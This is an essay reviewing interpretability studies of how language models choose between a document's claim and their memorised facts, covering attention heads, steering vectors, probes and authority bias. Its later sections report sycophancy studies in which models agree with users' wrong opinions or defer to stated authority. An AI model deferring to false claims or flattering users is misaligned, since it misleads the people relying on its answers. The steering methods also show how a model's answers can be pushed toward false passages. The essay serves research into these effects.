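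Much of what looked like recall was also copying. In 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains "Microsoft". When the heads were strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 percent of these cases and in only 23 percent of the rest. Campregher and colleagues also found that some heads in Pythia-6.9B favored the document for one kind of answer and memory for another. One head supported the document's answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language.

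Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia, but found far less specialization in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, their best interventions raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. In GPT-2, rephrasing the second sentence as a question raised it from 5 to about 50 percent, roughly as much as changing the attention heads did. Repeating the sentence had apparently led the model to finish it the same way, so repetition explains part of what looked like competition between memory and the text.

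### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, asked whether a head keeps its role when the document changes. They compared a one-sentence falsehood with a coherent passage that argued for the same false answer. In Gemma-2b, a small Google model, they took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in the one-sentence case. For two of the four, removal lowered that probability when the document was the coherent passage. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for example, raised it by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

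Li and colleagues describe this as context heads turning into memory heads. Jin and colleagues' definition would swap the labels, because a head whose removal helps the document's answer was supporting memory. The heads reverse roles under either naming, so "memory head" describes what a head does on a certain kind of prompt.

Interventions that work separately can also cancel out when combined. Given a coherent false passage, Gemma-2b assigned a probability of 0.03 to the answer from its memory. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later layers, so a head that Li and colleagues scored in the intact model may behave differently once other heads are removed.

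They illustrate this with a two-layer toy transformer. A head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, which lets a head in the second layer find the word to copy. That second head can also attend to the subject and write the remembered fact. Let C₁ be its attention score for the word to copy and C₂ its score for the subject, and let C₃ and C₄ be the strengths with which it writes the copied and the remembered answer. Attention takes the exponential of its scores, so the document's answer wins when

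exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄.

If C₁ is 2 and C₂, C₃ and C₄ are all 1, the document's answer outscores memory's by 7.4 to 2.7. Both heads now look like context heads. If the first is removed, the second can't find the word to copy and supplies the remembered fact instead. Removing both heads removes that fact too.

Their remedy, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), first uses only four examples to find attention heads that help the desired source across every type of conflict. It then runs the model once unmodified and saves these heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so the size of each correction comes from the unmodified model. The table shows how often the models gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact. Every false document contradicted the true answer.

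| Model and method | No document | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Pruning (PH3) | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Same approach, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Two runs (JuICE) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Pruning (PH3) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Same approach, one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
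| Two runs (JuICE) | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The gains in the last column are striking because the unchanged models almost never gave the true answer when a coherent passage contradicted it. The true answer was therefore still recoverable from a model that had just given the false one. JuICE can also make models follow the context more, and it raised Gemma-2b's average on five tests of this from 45.0 to 66.2 percent. However, Li and colleagues had to choose in advance which source to strengthen, because JuICE does not make that choice itself.

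### Stopping memory at the entity

Most of this work looks at the last token, where the document's answer and memory's answer come together. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that part of the outcome is settled earlier, at the tokens that identify the person or thing the question is about. They gave seven open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, a written document with a false claim about a celebrity, building or artwork. The question then identified the same subject by name or by picture.

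Models generally relied on memory more when a subject was pictured than when it was named. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the answer from memory for 2.2 percent of named buildings and 83.0 percent of pictured ones. But the gap nearly vanished in Gemma-3-27B, and most models showed little or no gap for birth years.

To explain the gap, the researchers stopped the name's tokens from attending to the document, which shifted the models' preference strongly toward memory. Most of that shift disappeared when they repeated the test with the feed-forward outputs at those tokens held at their original values. So the document had been acting mostly through the feed-forward blocks. Attention brought the document's claim to the name early on, and the blocks then contributed less of the remembered fact. Blocking attention changed little with pictures.

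Paraselli and colleagues argue that this happens because a model needs many layers to recognize who or what is in a picture, and by then the early feed-forward blocks have already run. When the researchers copied late-layer activations for the picture into the first layer, making the recognized subject available from the start, reliance on memory fell to about the level for names.

They describe early attention as detecting the conflict, but their blocking experiment can't establish that, because it removes everything the name's tokens receive from the document. A true statement about the same building might suppress recall just as well. The experiment does show that the document can weaken memory's answer before attention carries that answer to the last token, so the conflict isn't only a competition between two finished answers there.

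### What sets the balance

Studies of attention heads can show where "Rome" and "Paris" come from, which components carry them and how much each adds, but not why one answer wins on one prompt and the other on the next. In the toy transformer, no component compares the two sources, and the answer with the larger product wins. Li and colleagues note that in a real model the four strengths would vary with the input, and a theory of trust would have to explain what they vary with. The heads are the same on every prompt, yet Fouilhé and colleagues shifted one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points just by rewording the question.

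The network may have no specialized component that chooses between the document's answer and memory's. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on invented biographies, some of which contradicted each other, so the conflict lay entirely within memory. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty between the two answers appeared only from layer 40 onward. They found no universal heads for resolving such conflicts, and suggest that separate circuits carry the competing facts. A choice between context and memory could work differently.

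A signal spread across many components could still set the balance between the document and memory, and the one-dimensional knob of Minder and colleagues is a candidate. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) offers another. They took the average activation for sentences that mentioned the false answer in an unrelated context and subtracted the average for sentences that made a false claim about the subject. Adding the resulting vector restored recall, and subtracting it induced copying. They call copying easier to induce because an intervention a tenth as large was enough and worked at several places in the prompt, while recall returned only when they changed the activations at the tokens of the document's answer. Copying still had the lower peak success rate on one benchmark, where Gemma2-2B copied the false answer in up to 34 percent of cases after the intervention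 and recalled the true one in up to 66 percent.

By construction, this vector separates relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. A model should ignore a remark about gardening when the question is about geography, even if the source is reliable. Relevance may well strongly influence the balance between the document's answer and memory's in all these experiments, because none of them compared the same false claim from a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one.

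## Is there one direction that sets context against memory?

Even if no attention head compares the document with memory, the result of the comparison might appear as a single number in the residual stream. Minder and colleagues searched for such a number in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and found a direction that controls which source the model uses. Setting the coordinate along this direction high makes the model answer from the document, and setting it low makes the model answer from memory. Other teams have since controlled the same choice with other directions or with sets of features. Because these came from quite different comparisons, it isn't obvious that they represent the same thing, or that any of them represents trust.

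### Finding the knob

Minder and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in the source the model should use. Each prompt contained a document, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to consider only the context. The documents were mostly fluent paragraphs that a language model had written in support of false claims. One describes how a Finnish-born artist became an honorary citizen of Tunisia.

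They scored models by pair accuracy, which credits a model for a document and question only if it gives the document's answer under one instruction and the answer from its memory under the other. A model that always repeats the document answers half the prompts correctly but has a pair accuracy of zero. The team fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, on 2,048 examples until it reliably obeyed both instructions.

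The team next looked for the layers where the instruction takes effect. They ran the model on both versions of a prompt and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Testing every subset of the 32 layers would mean about four billion trials, so they instead copied from a growing block of layers, starting at the bottom, until the other run's answer became readable somewhere in the network. Then they dropped layers from the bottom of the block for as long as the answer stayed readable, and added any later layers that were suppressing it.

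Copying the activations from layers 12 to 16 was enough to turn a document answer into a memory answer, and the reverse. But when the copied activations switched the model to the document, the document's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to pass on something like the instruction, and later layers retrieve the matching answer. Layer 24 was necessary for retrieving either answer.

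The team then looked for a unit vector u in the residual stream after layer 16. They took a target prompt with activation h_t and a source prompt with the opposite instruction and activation h_s, and exchanged the coordinate along u:

h′ = (I − P)h_t + Ph_s.

Here P = uuᵀ is a rank-one projection, which keeps only the part of an activation that lies along u, and I − P keeps the rest. Training left the model's weights alone and adjusted only u, to minimize

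J(u) = −(1/N) Σ log p(source answer | target prompt, with h′ in place of h_t),

where the sum runs over N pairs of prompts. Suppose the target prompt tells the model to follow the document about Paris. The source answer is then "France". A vector u that gives "France" a probability of 0.9 after the exchange adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.30. Training therefore favors the direction along which a single exchanged number does most to reverse the instruction.

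### Steering without the instruction

To test the direction, Minder and colleagues removed the instruction and set the coordinate in one layer to +6 to favor the document or −6 to favor memory. In the fine-tuned model, this reproduced most of the instruction's effect, with a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent when the instruction was in the prompt.

The training objective rewarded this kind of control, which makes that result less surprising. Transfer to models that were not part of the training is better evidence. In the ordinary instruct model, which had not been trained on the task, the same vector and settings gave 73 percent, well above what written instructions achieved there, so fine-tuning had not created the direction from nothing. The vector also worked on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning and on arithmetic with altered rules, although models followed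 the document more easily when they could copy the answer from it.

Steering the base model, which had no training in following instructions, gave a pair accuracy of 0 percent when the prompt contained no examples. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering the base model gave a higher pair accuracy than the written instructions did, and higher than steering the fine-tuned model. Since the direction clearly had an effect when there were examples, the zero probably means that the base model couldn't do the task without them.

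The team repeated the procedure in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and found a working direction in each. The settings were −100 for memory and 150 for the document in Gemma, and 5 for memory and −5 for the document in Mistral. The signs are reversed in Mistral, but this has no significance because u and −u describe the same line. Each model family has its own activation space, so these are three separate directions with a similar effect.

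Minder and colleagues also measured the coordinate without intervening, comparing its average under the two instructions in each version of Llama. Versions with a larger gap between the averages tended to have higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlations in Gemma and Mistral were above 0.87. This is some evidence that models use the direction without intervention, but it is not strong evidence, because a model that barely understands the instructions would probably show less separation along many directions, including ones that have no effect on the answer.

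### One direction or many features?

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that contradicted their memory, with no instruction about which to follow, and sorted the prompts by which answer the model gave. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the last token into features. They ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reveals about which answer the model will give, and kept a small set from the top, fewer than 0.05 percent of the features in Gemma-2-9B.

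Their edit depends on the prompt. To push a model toward memory, they subtract features associated with answers from the document and add features associated with answers from memory. Suppose a document feature averages 3 when the model follows the document, but is only 2 on this prompt. They subtract 2, because subtracting 3 would take the feature below zero. If a memory feature averages 4 when the model answers from memory, but is only 1 on this prompt, they add 3 to bring it up to that average. They then convert the changes back into ordinary activations, scale them, and apply them in several layers.

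On NQ-Swap, a set of passages with altered answers, this method could raise either Llama3-8B's rate of memory answers, from 26.6 to 47.5 percent, or its rate of document answers, from 42.7 to 77.7 percent. The method stopped working when the researchers applied fixed amounts to every prompt. When they only removed features, the model gave neither answer, and when they only added features, it did worse than with no steering. Setting a coordinate, as Minder and colleagues did, also removes its previous value.

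Adding a fixed vector can work too. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the average activations for questions on their own and subtracted the average for the same questions after a false passage. They used the layer where the two averages differed most in direction (layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B). Vectors from random splits of the data had almost no effect. They also ran the earlier methods on the same four models. The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap answers that contained the desired answer and not the other one.

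| Model and desired source | Unsteered | Minder and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory | 33.7 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory | 46.5 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, memory | 32.8 | 58.6 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-7B, memory | 42.2 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, document | 49.4 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, document | 36.7 | 46.1 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
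| Gemma-2-9B, document | 52.6 | 60.7 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, document | 45.8 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 |

All three methods could shift all four models both toward the context and toward memory, so the basic finding replicates. A single direction did about as well as a set of features. I would give little weight to the differences between methods, because the researchers were comparing their own method with competing ones.

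The effects are often modest, though. The best method got Llama to answer from memory on only 58.7 percent of questions, even though the questions were chosen because the model knew the answers. In some cases the answer did not change at all. After a passage that placed the George V Coast in Africa, one model kept answering "Africa" instead of "Antarctica" at every strength the team tried.

A vector learned on NQ-Swap also worked on other sets of questions, but unevenly. In Llama it raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 15.8 to 83.9 percent on ParaConflict, a set of coherent false passages, but only from 35.7 to 38.9 percent on CounterFact. If one direction set the balance between context and memory everywhere, the results should have been more even. Lou and colleagues call the direction a useful control axis and say that attention heads and other circuits may also be involved.

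### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

Farahani and colleagues named their paper after an asymmetry between the two ways of pushing a model. Their vector v is the average activation for irrelevant sentences minus the average for relevant ones, computed from 7,642 data points covering 27 kinds of fact. For example, one question asks which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the true answer is Antarctica. The relevant sentence states that it is in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a popular source of heirloom seeds. They took the activations at the tokens for the false answer, here "Americas".

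Adding a positive multiple of v at those tokens should make a false claim look irrelevant, so the model answers from memory. Adding a negative multiple should make a passing mention look like an answer. The researchers tested recall on confident false claims, which the models had almost always copied. They tested copying on vague sentences, such as one saying that official logs include an entry for the false answer. A strength of +30 restored recall, and −3 induced copying. The table shows the best rate over all layers, in percent, on two sets of questions.

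| Model | Recall, PopQA | Recall, EntityQuestions | Copying, PopQA | Copying, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 | 53 | 34 | 38 |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74 | 74 | 46 | 39 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25 | 36 | 15 | 17 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Farahani and colleagues also report 42 percent for Gemma's recall on EntityQuestions and 54 percent for T5Gemma's copying on PopQA.

Restoring recall was more successful than inducing copying by these numbers, but it sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Copying needed less strength, worked in more places, and did little damage to the text. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the output became incoherent, though it often still scored well because it contained the desired answer.

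Attention patterns in Gemma may explain why recall returned only after edits at the false answer. After such an edit, attention to the false answer dropped in later layers, attention to the subject rose, and the true answer then overtook the false one. The researchers argue that the model has already accepted the document's claim by the last token.

Since v is the difference between two averages, adding it once moves an average relevant activation to the position of an average irrelevant one. If the model's choice depended mainly on position along v, a strength of 1 should have been enough, but Farahani and colleagues found it too weak. A strength of 30 pushes the activation far past anything irrelevant sentences normally produce. Adding v can control the answer, but the strength required is a reason to doubt that the model's ordinary choice depends on v.

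The asymmetry may also be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the models to copy the shortest exact answer from the context if there was one, and to use their own knowledge otherwise. Restoring recall therefore meant working against that instruction. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have shaped what they measured.

It is unclear from other studies whether the asymmetry is general. Zhao and colleagues found that every method they tried was less effective at pushing models toward memory than toward the document. In Llama3-8B, their own method gained 20.9 points toward memory and 35.0 toward the document. But when Lou and colleagues ran the same method on Llama-3.1-8B, it gained 25.0 points toward memory and only 3.3 toward the document. The two studies used different prompts, scoring rules and versions of Llama, and one or more of these differences must have reversed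 the pattern.

Steering in either direction also damaged the output. On one set of questions, at the strengths Lou and colleagues selected, Llama's valid responses fell from 1,047 to 749 when they steered toward memory and to 706 when they steered toward the document.

### Reading where an answer came from

A probe can detect whether a model drew its answer from the context or from memory, without changing that answer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe on Wikipedia passages that left the model only one possible source. They deleted names the model could already recall, so it had to supply them from memory, and kept names it could not recall, so it had to take them from the passage. The probe then had to identify the source from the model's activations.

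The best probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Classifiers given only the words of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the result but not most of it. The probes also transferred to one set of questions with passages and one without, with accuracies of 0.94 and above. A probe that detected only whether a passage was present would have done well on both sets. To check for this, the researchers paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, and the probe still attributed 92 percent of the answers to memory.

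In a harder test, the researchers put the correct answer, word for word, into an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score dropped to 0.724, and a small neural network's dropped to 0.541, close to guessing. Both had apparently learned, in part, to detect whether the answer appears anywhere in the context, though the linear probe had learned something more as well.

Boer and colleagues did not steer with their probe, so they showed only that the difference between using context and using memory can be decoded from activations. In their training examples, the model never had to choose between the two, as it did in Minder and colleagues' study, because only one source was available. The probe may therefore detect copying and recall but not whatever selects between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the most weight to layer 16 when reading the first word of the answer, and Minder and colleagues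 also found their knob at that layer. But a layer has room for thousands of directions, so this doesn't show that the probe's direction and the knob are the same.

A direction that separates cases well can still work poorly for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 for success and caused refusals and repetition, while steering along the average of four separate probes scored 0.530.

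Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a similar gap with prompts that gave an object two colors, such as blue in reality and green in a painting. Simple hand-built edits failed to control which color the model named, but edits to a learned subspace of at most four dimensions succeeded. They point out that a subspace trained to make exchanges succeed may do so without being the mechanism the model itself uses. This caution also applies to Minder and colleagues' knob, which was trained in a similar way. The risk seems smaller for the knob, because a single direction leaves little room for fitting the training objective and the knob also worked in models not used in training.

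### What do these directions encode?

The table sets out the contrast behind each result and an explanation other than trust.

| Study | Contrast | What the direction may track instead of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Told to use the document, or told to ignore it | Which source the prompt asks for |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model gave the document's answer, or memory's | Confidence in memory |
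| Farahani and colleagues | Irrelevant sentence, or relevant one | Relevance |
| Boer and colleagues | Answer only in the passage, or only in memory | Whether the answer appears in the text |
| Lou and colleagues | Question alone, or after a false passage | Whether there is a passage at all |

Minder and colleagues' knob could represent which source the model is supposed to use, rather than which source it trusts. An employee told to go by the manual can do so whether or not she thinks it is right. The knob can't measure obedience in general, because the model obeyed in both halves of every training pair. Steering also works without an instruction, but setting the knob might simply have the same effect as giving one. Minder and colleagues leave open whether their direction also influences instruction-following more broadly.

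Lou and colleagues offer some evidence on this connection, but only for their own vector, which they learned from factual conflicts. They applied it to MemoTrap, where an instruction asks for an unexpected ending to a familiar phrase. Pushing Llama toward the context raised the share of endings that obeyed the instruction from 30.0 to 53.3 percent. On two general tests of instruction-following, the same kind of push improved the four models by only 0.4 to 4.3 points. So the vector seems to matter most when a claim or command in the prompt conflicts with something the model has memorized. That would make its role broader than trust in a document but narrower than following instructions in general.

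To test whether the vector depends on conflict, the same team built two more vectors in the same way, one from passages that agreed with memory and one from irrelevant passages. The cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Some of this similarity arises because all three vectors start from the same average for the question alone.

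The behavioral comparison is stronger evidence that much of the apparent preference for memory can come from making the activations resemble those for a question without a passage. On ParaConflict, the conflict vector raised the share of memory answers from 15.9 to 86.5 percent, and the vector from irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0 percent. Across four sets of questions, the irrelevant-passage vector produced between about half and four-fifths of the conflict vector's gain toward memory.

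The conflict vector had a clearer advantage in pushing the model toward the document. On ParaConflict it raised document answers from 81.7 to 96.5 percent, while the irrelevant-passage vector raised them only to 83.2 percent. Lou and colleagues conclude that their direction captures more than sensitivity to context. That seems right, but what else it captures need not be a judgment about sources. They kept only questions on which the false passage changed the model's answer, so the conflict vector also captures whatever happens in the model when it is about to give a false answer.

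Their vector also lowers accuracy when the prompt contains no conflicting passage, which a pure shift toward memory should not do. Without steering, the model answered every selected question correctly in this setting. Steering it toward memory lowered its accuracy to between 80.8 and 98.0 percent, depending on the questions.

Zhao and colleagues' contrast uses prompts without instructions, each with a conflicting passage. But they grouped the prompts by the model's answers, and the model would be more likely to keep its own answer on facts it had learned well. Their features could therefore track confidence in memory, which is separate from trust in the source under Bayes' rule.

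Another result from the same study is hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction sets how much a model trusts a source. Zhao and colleagues had trained a probe to detect whether a passage conflicted with memory, and it worked best in the middle layers. Steering a model toward memory made the conflict harder for the probe to detect, and steering it toward the document made the conflict easier to detect. If steering toward memory only lowered trust in the source, the activations should still show that the document disagreed with memory. Instead, it seems to make them look as if there had been no disagreement.

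The obvious interpretation of Farahani and colleagues' vector is that it represents relevance, since their prompt made relevance the rule for when to copy from the context. The relevant sentences in their published examples end with "according to records", which lends the claim a little authority. In Gemma2-2B and OLMo, the vector could not have picked up authority from that phrase, because the phrase comes after the false answer and a token in these models can't carry information from later text.

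Another possibility is that a direction between context and memory selects between "according to this text" and "in reality", much as a reader can answer questions about a novel without believing it. The experiment by Steele and colleagues suggests this, because a subspace they trained on one kind of non-actual setting, such as a hypothetical, also controlled answers about others, such as a character's beliefs or the past. The connection is speculative, since both colors in their prompts came from the context and the model's memory played no part.

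None of these studies varied how reliable the source was. If Minder and colleagues' coordinate reflects trust, it should be higher when an encyclopedia makes a claim than when an anonymous post makes the same claim. If it only records which source the model was asked to use, it should be the same in both cases, even though changing it by hand would still change the answer.

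## Does the model itself use such a direction when a claim sounds authoritative?

To find out whether a model uses a trust direction when nobody intervenes, researchers have to change how trustworthy a claim appears without changing the claim. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) comes closest to doing this. Its prompts state either that the grass is definitely purple or that there is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple, and then ask what color the grass is. The model's memory supports green in both cases. The authority gap is the difference between the two prompts in how often the model answers "purple". Researchers can then ask how much of this gap passes through a given direction.

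### How much does stated authority matter?

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question was followed by a one-line hint that a certain person thinks the answer is, for example, B. In medicine, the person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 percent of one set of medical questions correctly without a hint. A physician's correct hint raised accuracy to 92.4 percent, while a physician's wrong hint lowered it to 18.7 percent and made the model more confident. A first-year student's wrong hint lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

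This behavior, which Mammen and colleagues call authority bias, may be reasonable. By these figures, following the physician would improve the model's overall accuracy if more than about 48 percent of the physician's hints were right. The 12.7-point drop in accuracy after a student's *correct* hint is harder to justify, since it looks as if the model treated the student's suggestion as evidence against an answer.

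The researchers also conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as other models. However, they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models wrote no reasoning. Several models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on these questions, which suggests that this way of reading answers didn't work well for them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found nearly the opposite when users themselves claimed expertise. Seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average, but the user's stated level of expertise changed that rate by at most 4.4 percentage points within any one model. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, suggest the effect was small because the levels described competence rather than institutional rank, the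 expertise often didn't match the question, and anyone can claim to be an expert. The point about rank is only partly convincing, because some of the advanced users introduced themselves as professors.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, to find out where the ranking of sources comes from. They measured how far each hint moved the log-odds of the suggested answer. The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training usually widened the differences between sources but rarely reversed their order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between hints, the hint that moved the base model more also moved the finished model more. Models therefore seem to learn the ranking from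 ordinary text rather than from training to please users.

Yao and colleagues also found that merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement. Much of what looks like trust in a source may therefore be a response to the answer appearing in the prompt. Shih and colleagues largely avoid this problem because both of their prompts mention purple.

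### Separating authority from the answer

High-authority and low-authority conflict prompts often lead to different answers, so a direction computed from them might separate "purple" from "green" rather than firm statements from rumors. To prevent this, Shih and colleagues used only prompts in which the context agreed with memory, such as a firm statement that the grass is green and a rumor that it is green. At each layer, they took the mean activation at the last token over 200 prompts of each kind and subtracted the low-authority mean from the high-authority mean to get d. The unit vector along d is s.

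The prompts covered 12 colors in balanced numbers, so d should not favor any color. However, d can still include other differences between a firm statement and a rumor, such as the model's confidence in the answer it is about to give.

The team then steered Qwen2.5-7B on conflict prompts. Adding four times d to the low-authority prompts raised the rate at which the model followed the context from 14 to 76 percent, and subtracting three times d from the high-authority prompts lowered it from 90 to 6 percent. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. In 76 percent of examples, the color that gained most from steering was the one the context supported.

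The team computed separate directions from differences in wording, source credibility, cited evidence and consensus. In both Qwen and Llama, each direction increased context-following on prompts that used the other signs of authority, so these directions don't just respond to confident words like "definitely".

A speaker's confidence was the exception. In Qwen, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed context-following by only about one percentage point, and the resulting direction had little effect on any kind of prompt. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding about users who claim expertise. But Yao and colleagues, who also tested Qwen2.5-7B, found that models generally gave more weight to a user who was "quite sure" than to one who thought the answer "might be" right. They measured log-odds on exam questions, which can detect a shift too small to change the model's answer about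 the color of grass.

### Exchanging the model's own values

Steering with three or four times d pushes the activations well past the average natural difference between the prompts, so Shih and colleagues also used coordinate exchange, the method Minder and colleagues used to learn their knob. They paired each high-authority conflict prompt with a low-authority prompt making the same claim, and gave each prompt its partner's original coordinate along s. They did this at eight layers in a single run, and the model recomputed the later activations after each edit.

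To summarize the results, they defined gap closure as

gap closure = [(rise in the low-authority rate) + (fall in the high-authority rate)] / (original gap),

where each rate is the share of prompts on which the model follows the context. Suppose a model follows high-authority claims 90 percent of the time and low-authority claims 14 percent, a gap of 76 points. If the exchange raises the low rate to 40 percent and lowers the high rate to 64 percent, the gap closure is (26 + 26)/76, or 68 percent. But an exchange that completely swapped the two rates would score 200 percent, because the formula adds the two effects. The average effect of one exchange in this example is only 34 percent of the gap.

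| Model | Gap closure, percent | 95 percent interval | Average effect of one exchange, percent of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 61–75 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 48–64 | 28 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30 | 25–37 | 15 |

These effects are the best evidence so far that models use an authority-related direction when nobody is steering them. But about two-thirds of the effect of authority remained after the exchange in Qwen, and about 85 percent remained in OLMo. The remaining effect may depend on other directions, or on layers and tokens that the researchers did not edit.

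Exchanging coordinates along random directions had almost no effect. This is a weak control, because a random direction captures little of the variation that occurs naturally in a model's activations. Shih and colleagues therefore also built control directions from differences between real activations, after removing the component along s. The authority direction had about seven times the effect of the best of these controls in Qwen, but only 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Compared with controls matched to the overall pattern of variation in the activations, the authority direction had only 1.2 times the effect in Llama and a marginally larger effect in OLMo. The evidence that the effect is specific to authority is therefore much stronger for Qwen than for the other two models.

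The main color experiment tested the direction on the same objects used to compute it. When the team repeated the procedure in Qwen with 24 new objects, the average effect of one exchange was 32.6 percent of the gap, nearly the same as before.

They then added as many as three more directions, computed from conflict prompts. The effect rose to 69.1 percent with one added direction and 83.6 percent with three. But when they shuffled the authority labels before computing the directions, the sets of two directions matched or beat the real set in all 99 attempts, and the sets of four did so in 66 of 99. The extra directions clearly influence the answer, but they need not represent authority. Exchanging more of the activation also transfers more of whatever else differs between the prompts, which may include the answer the model is forming.

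### Does the direction work on other questions?

A general representation of trust should work for any subject. Shih and colleagues tested this in the same eight layers of Qwen with questions about what objects are made of. Exchanging coordinates along directions computed from material prompts closed 57 percent of the gap on these questions. Using directions computed from color prompts closed only 9 percent, and the best control closed 4 percent. Similarly, on color questions, directions from color prompts closed 74 percent of the gap and directions from material prompts closed 21 percent.

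The team also kept the material directions but inserted coordinates measured on color prompts, which closed 68 percent of the gap. When they broke the match between the inserted values and high or low authority, the insertion closed only 8 percent.

Geometry probably explains why the values transfer between tasks when the directions don't. Suppose the high- and low-authority material prompts differ by 10 units along the material direction, and the color direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it. The two prompts then differ by only 10 × 0.4 = 4 units along the color direction. Exchanging their coordinates moves the activation 4 units along the color direction, which is only 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 units along the material direction, or 16 percent of the natural change. Using the material direction and taking only the value from a color prompt avoids this loss, as long as high and low authority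 have roughly similar values in the two tasks.

Inserting values could also succeed with less shared machinery than the result might suggest. Inserting the average value for high or low authority worked about as well as inserting the value from an individual color prompt. Color averages closed 70 percent of the gap, and material averages closed 77 percent. The inserted number only had to indicate high or low authority, and the researchers had already found where to insert it by studying material prompts.

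Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found more transfer with larger models. In seven of the eight models they tested, a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" changed between 45 and 88 percent of correct answers. In the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, it changed 0.6 percent. They computed a direction from trivia questions and removed it while models answered questions about everyday physical tasks. Agreement with the wrong source fell from 57.3 to 4.5 percent in Qwen3.5-27B, and by 15 to 23 percentage points in three other open models. The sizes of these drops are uncertain, because agreement after removal for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was 73.0 percent in the main results but 6.2 percent in a separate set of runs.

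A related direction also transferred when the endorsement appeared in a block labeled as a retrieved document. Removing the direction lowered agreement with the wrong answer by 22 to 31 points, although Kumar and Chopra chose the layer with the largest effect in each case.

The two studies may disagree because their directions come from different comparisons. Kumar and Chopra compared prompts with an endorsement to prompts without one, so their directions partly reflect whether an endorsement is present, and that signal could well be similar across tasks. Shih and colleagues compared two levels of authority for a claim that was always present, which is closer to the question of trust.

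Another experiment by Kumar and Chopra did isolate the difference between sources. They kept the wrong answer the same and attributed it either to a verified source or to the user. The two endorsements changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.995 in the layers they used. Yet in three models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11.

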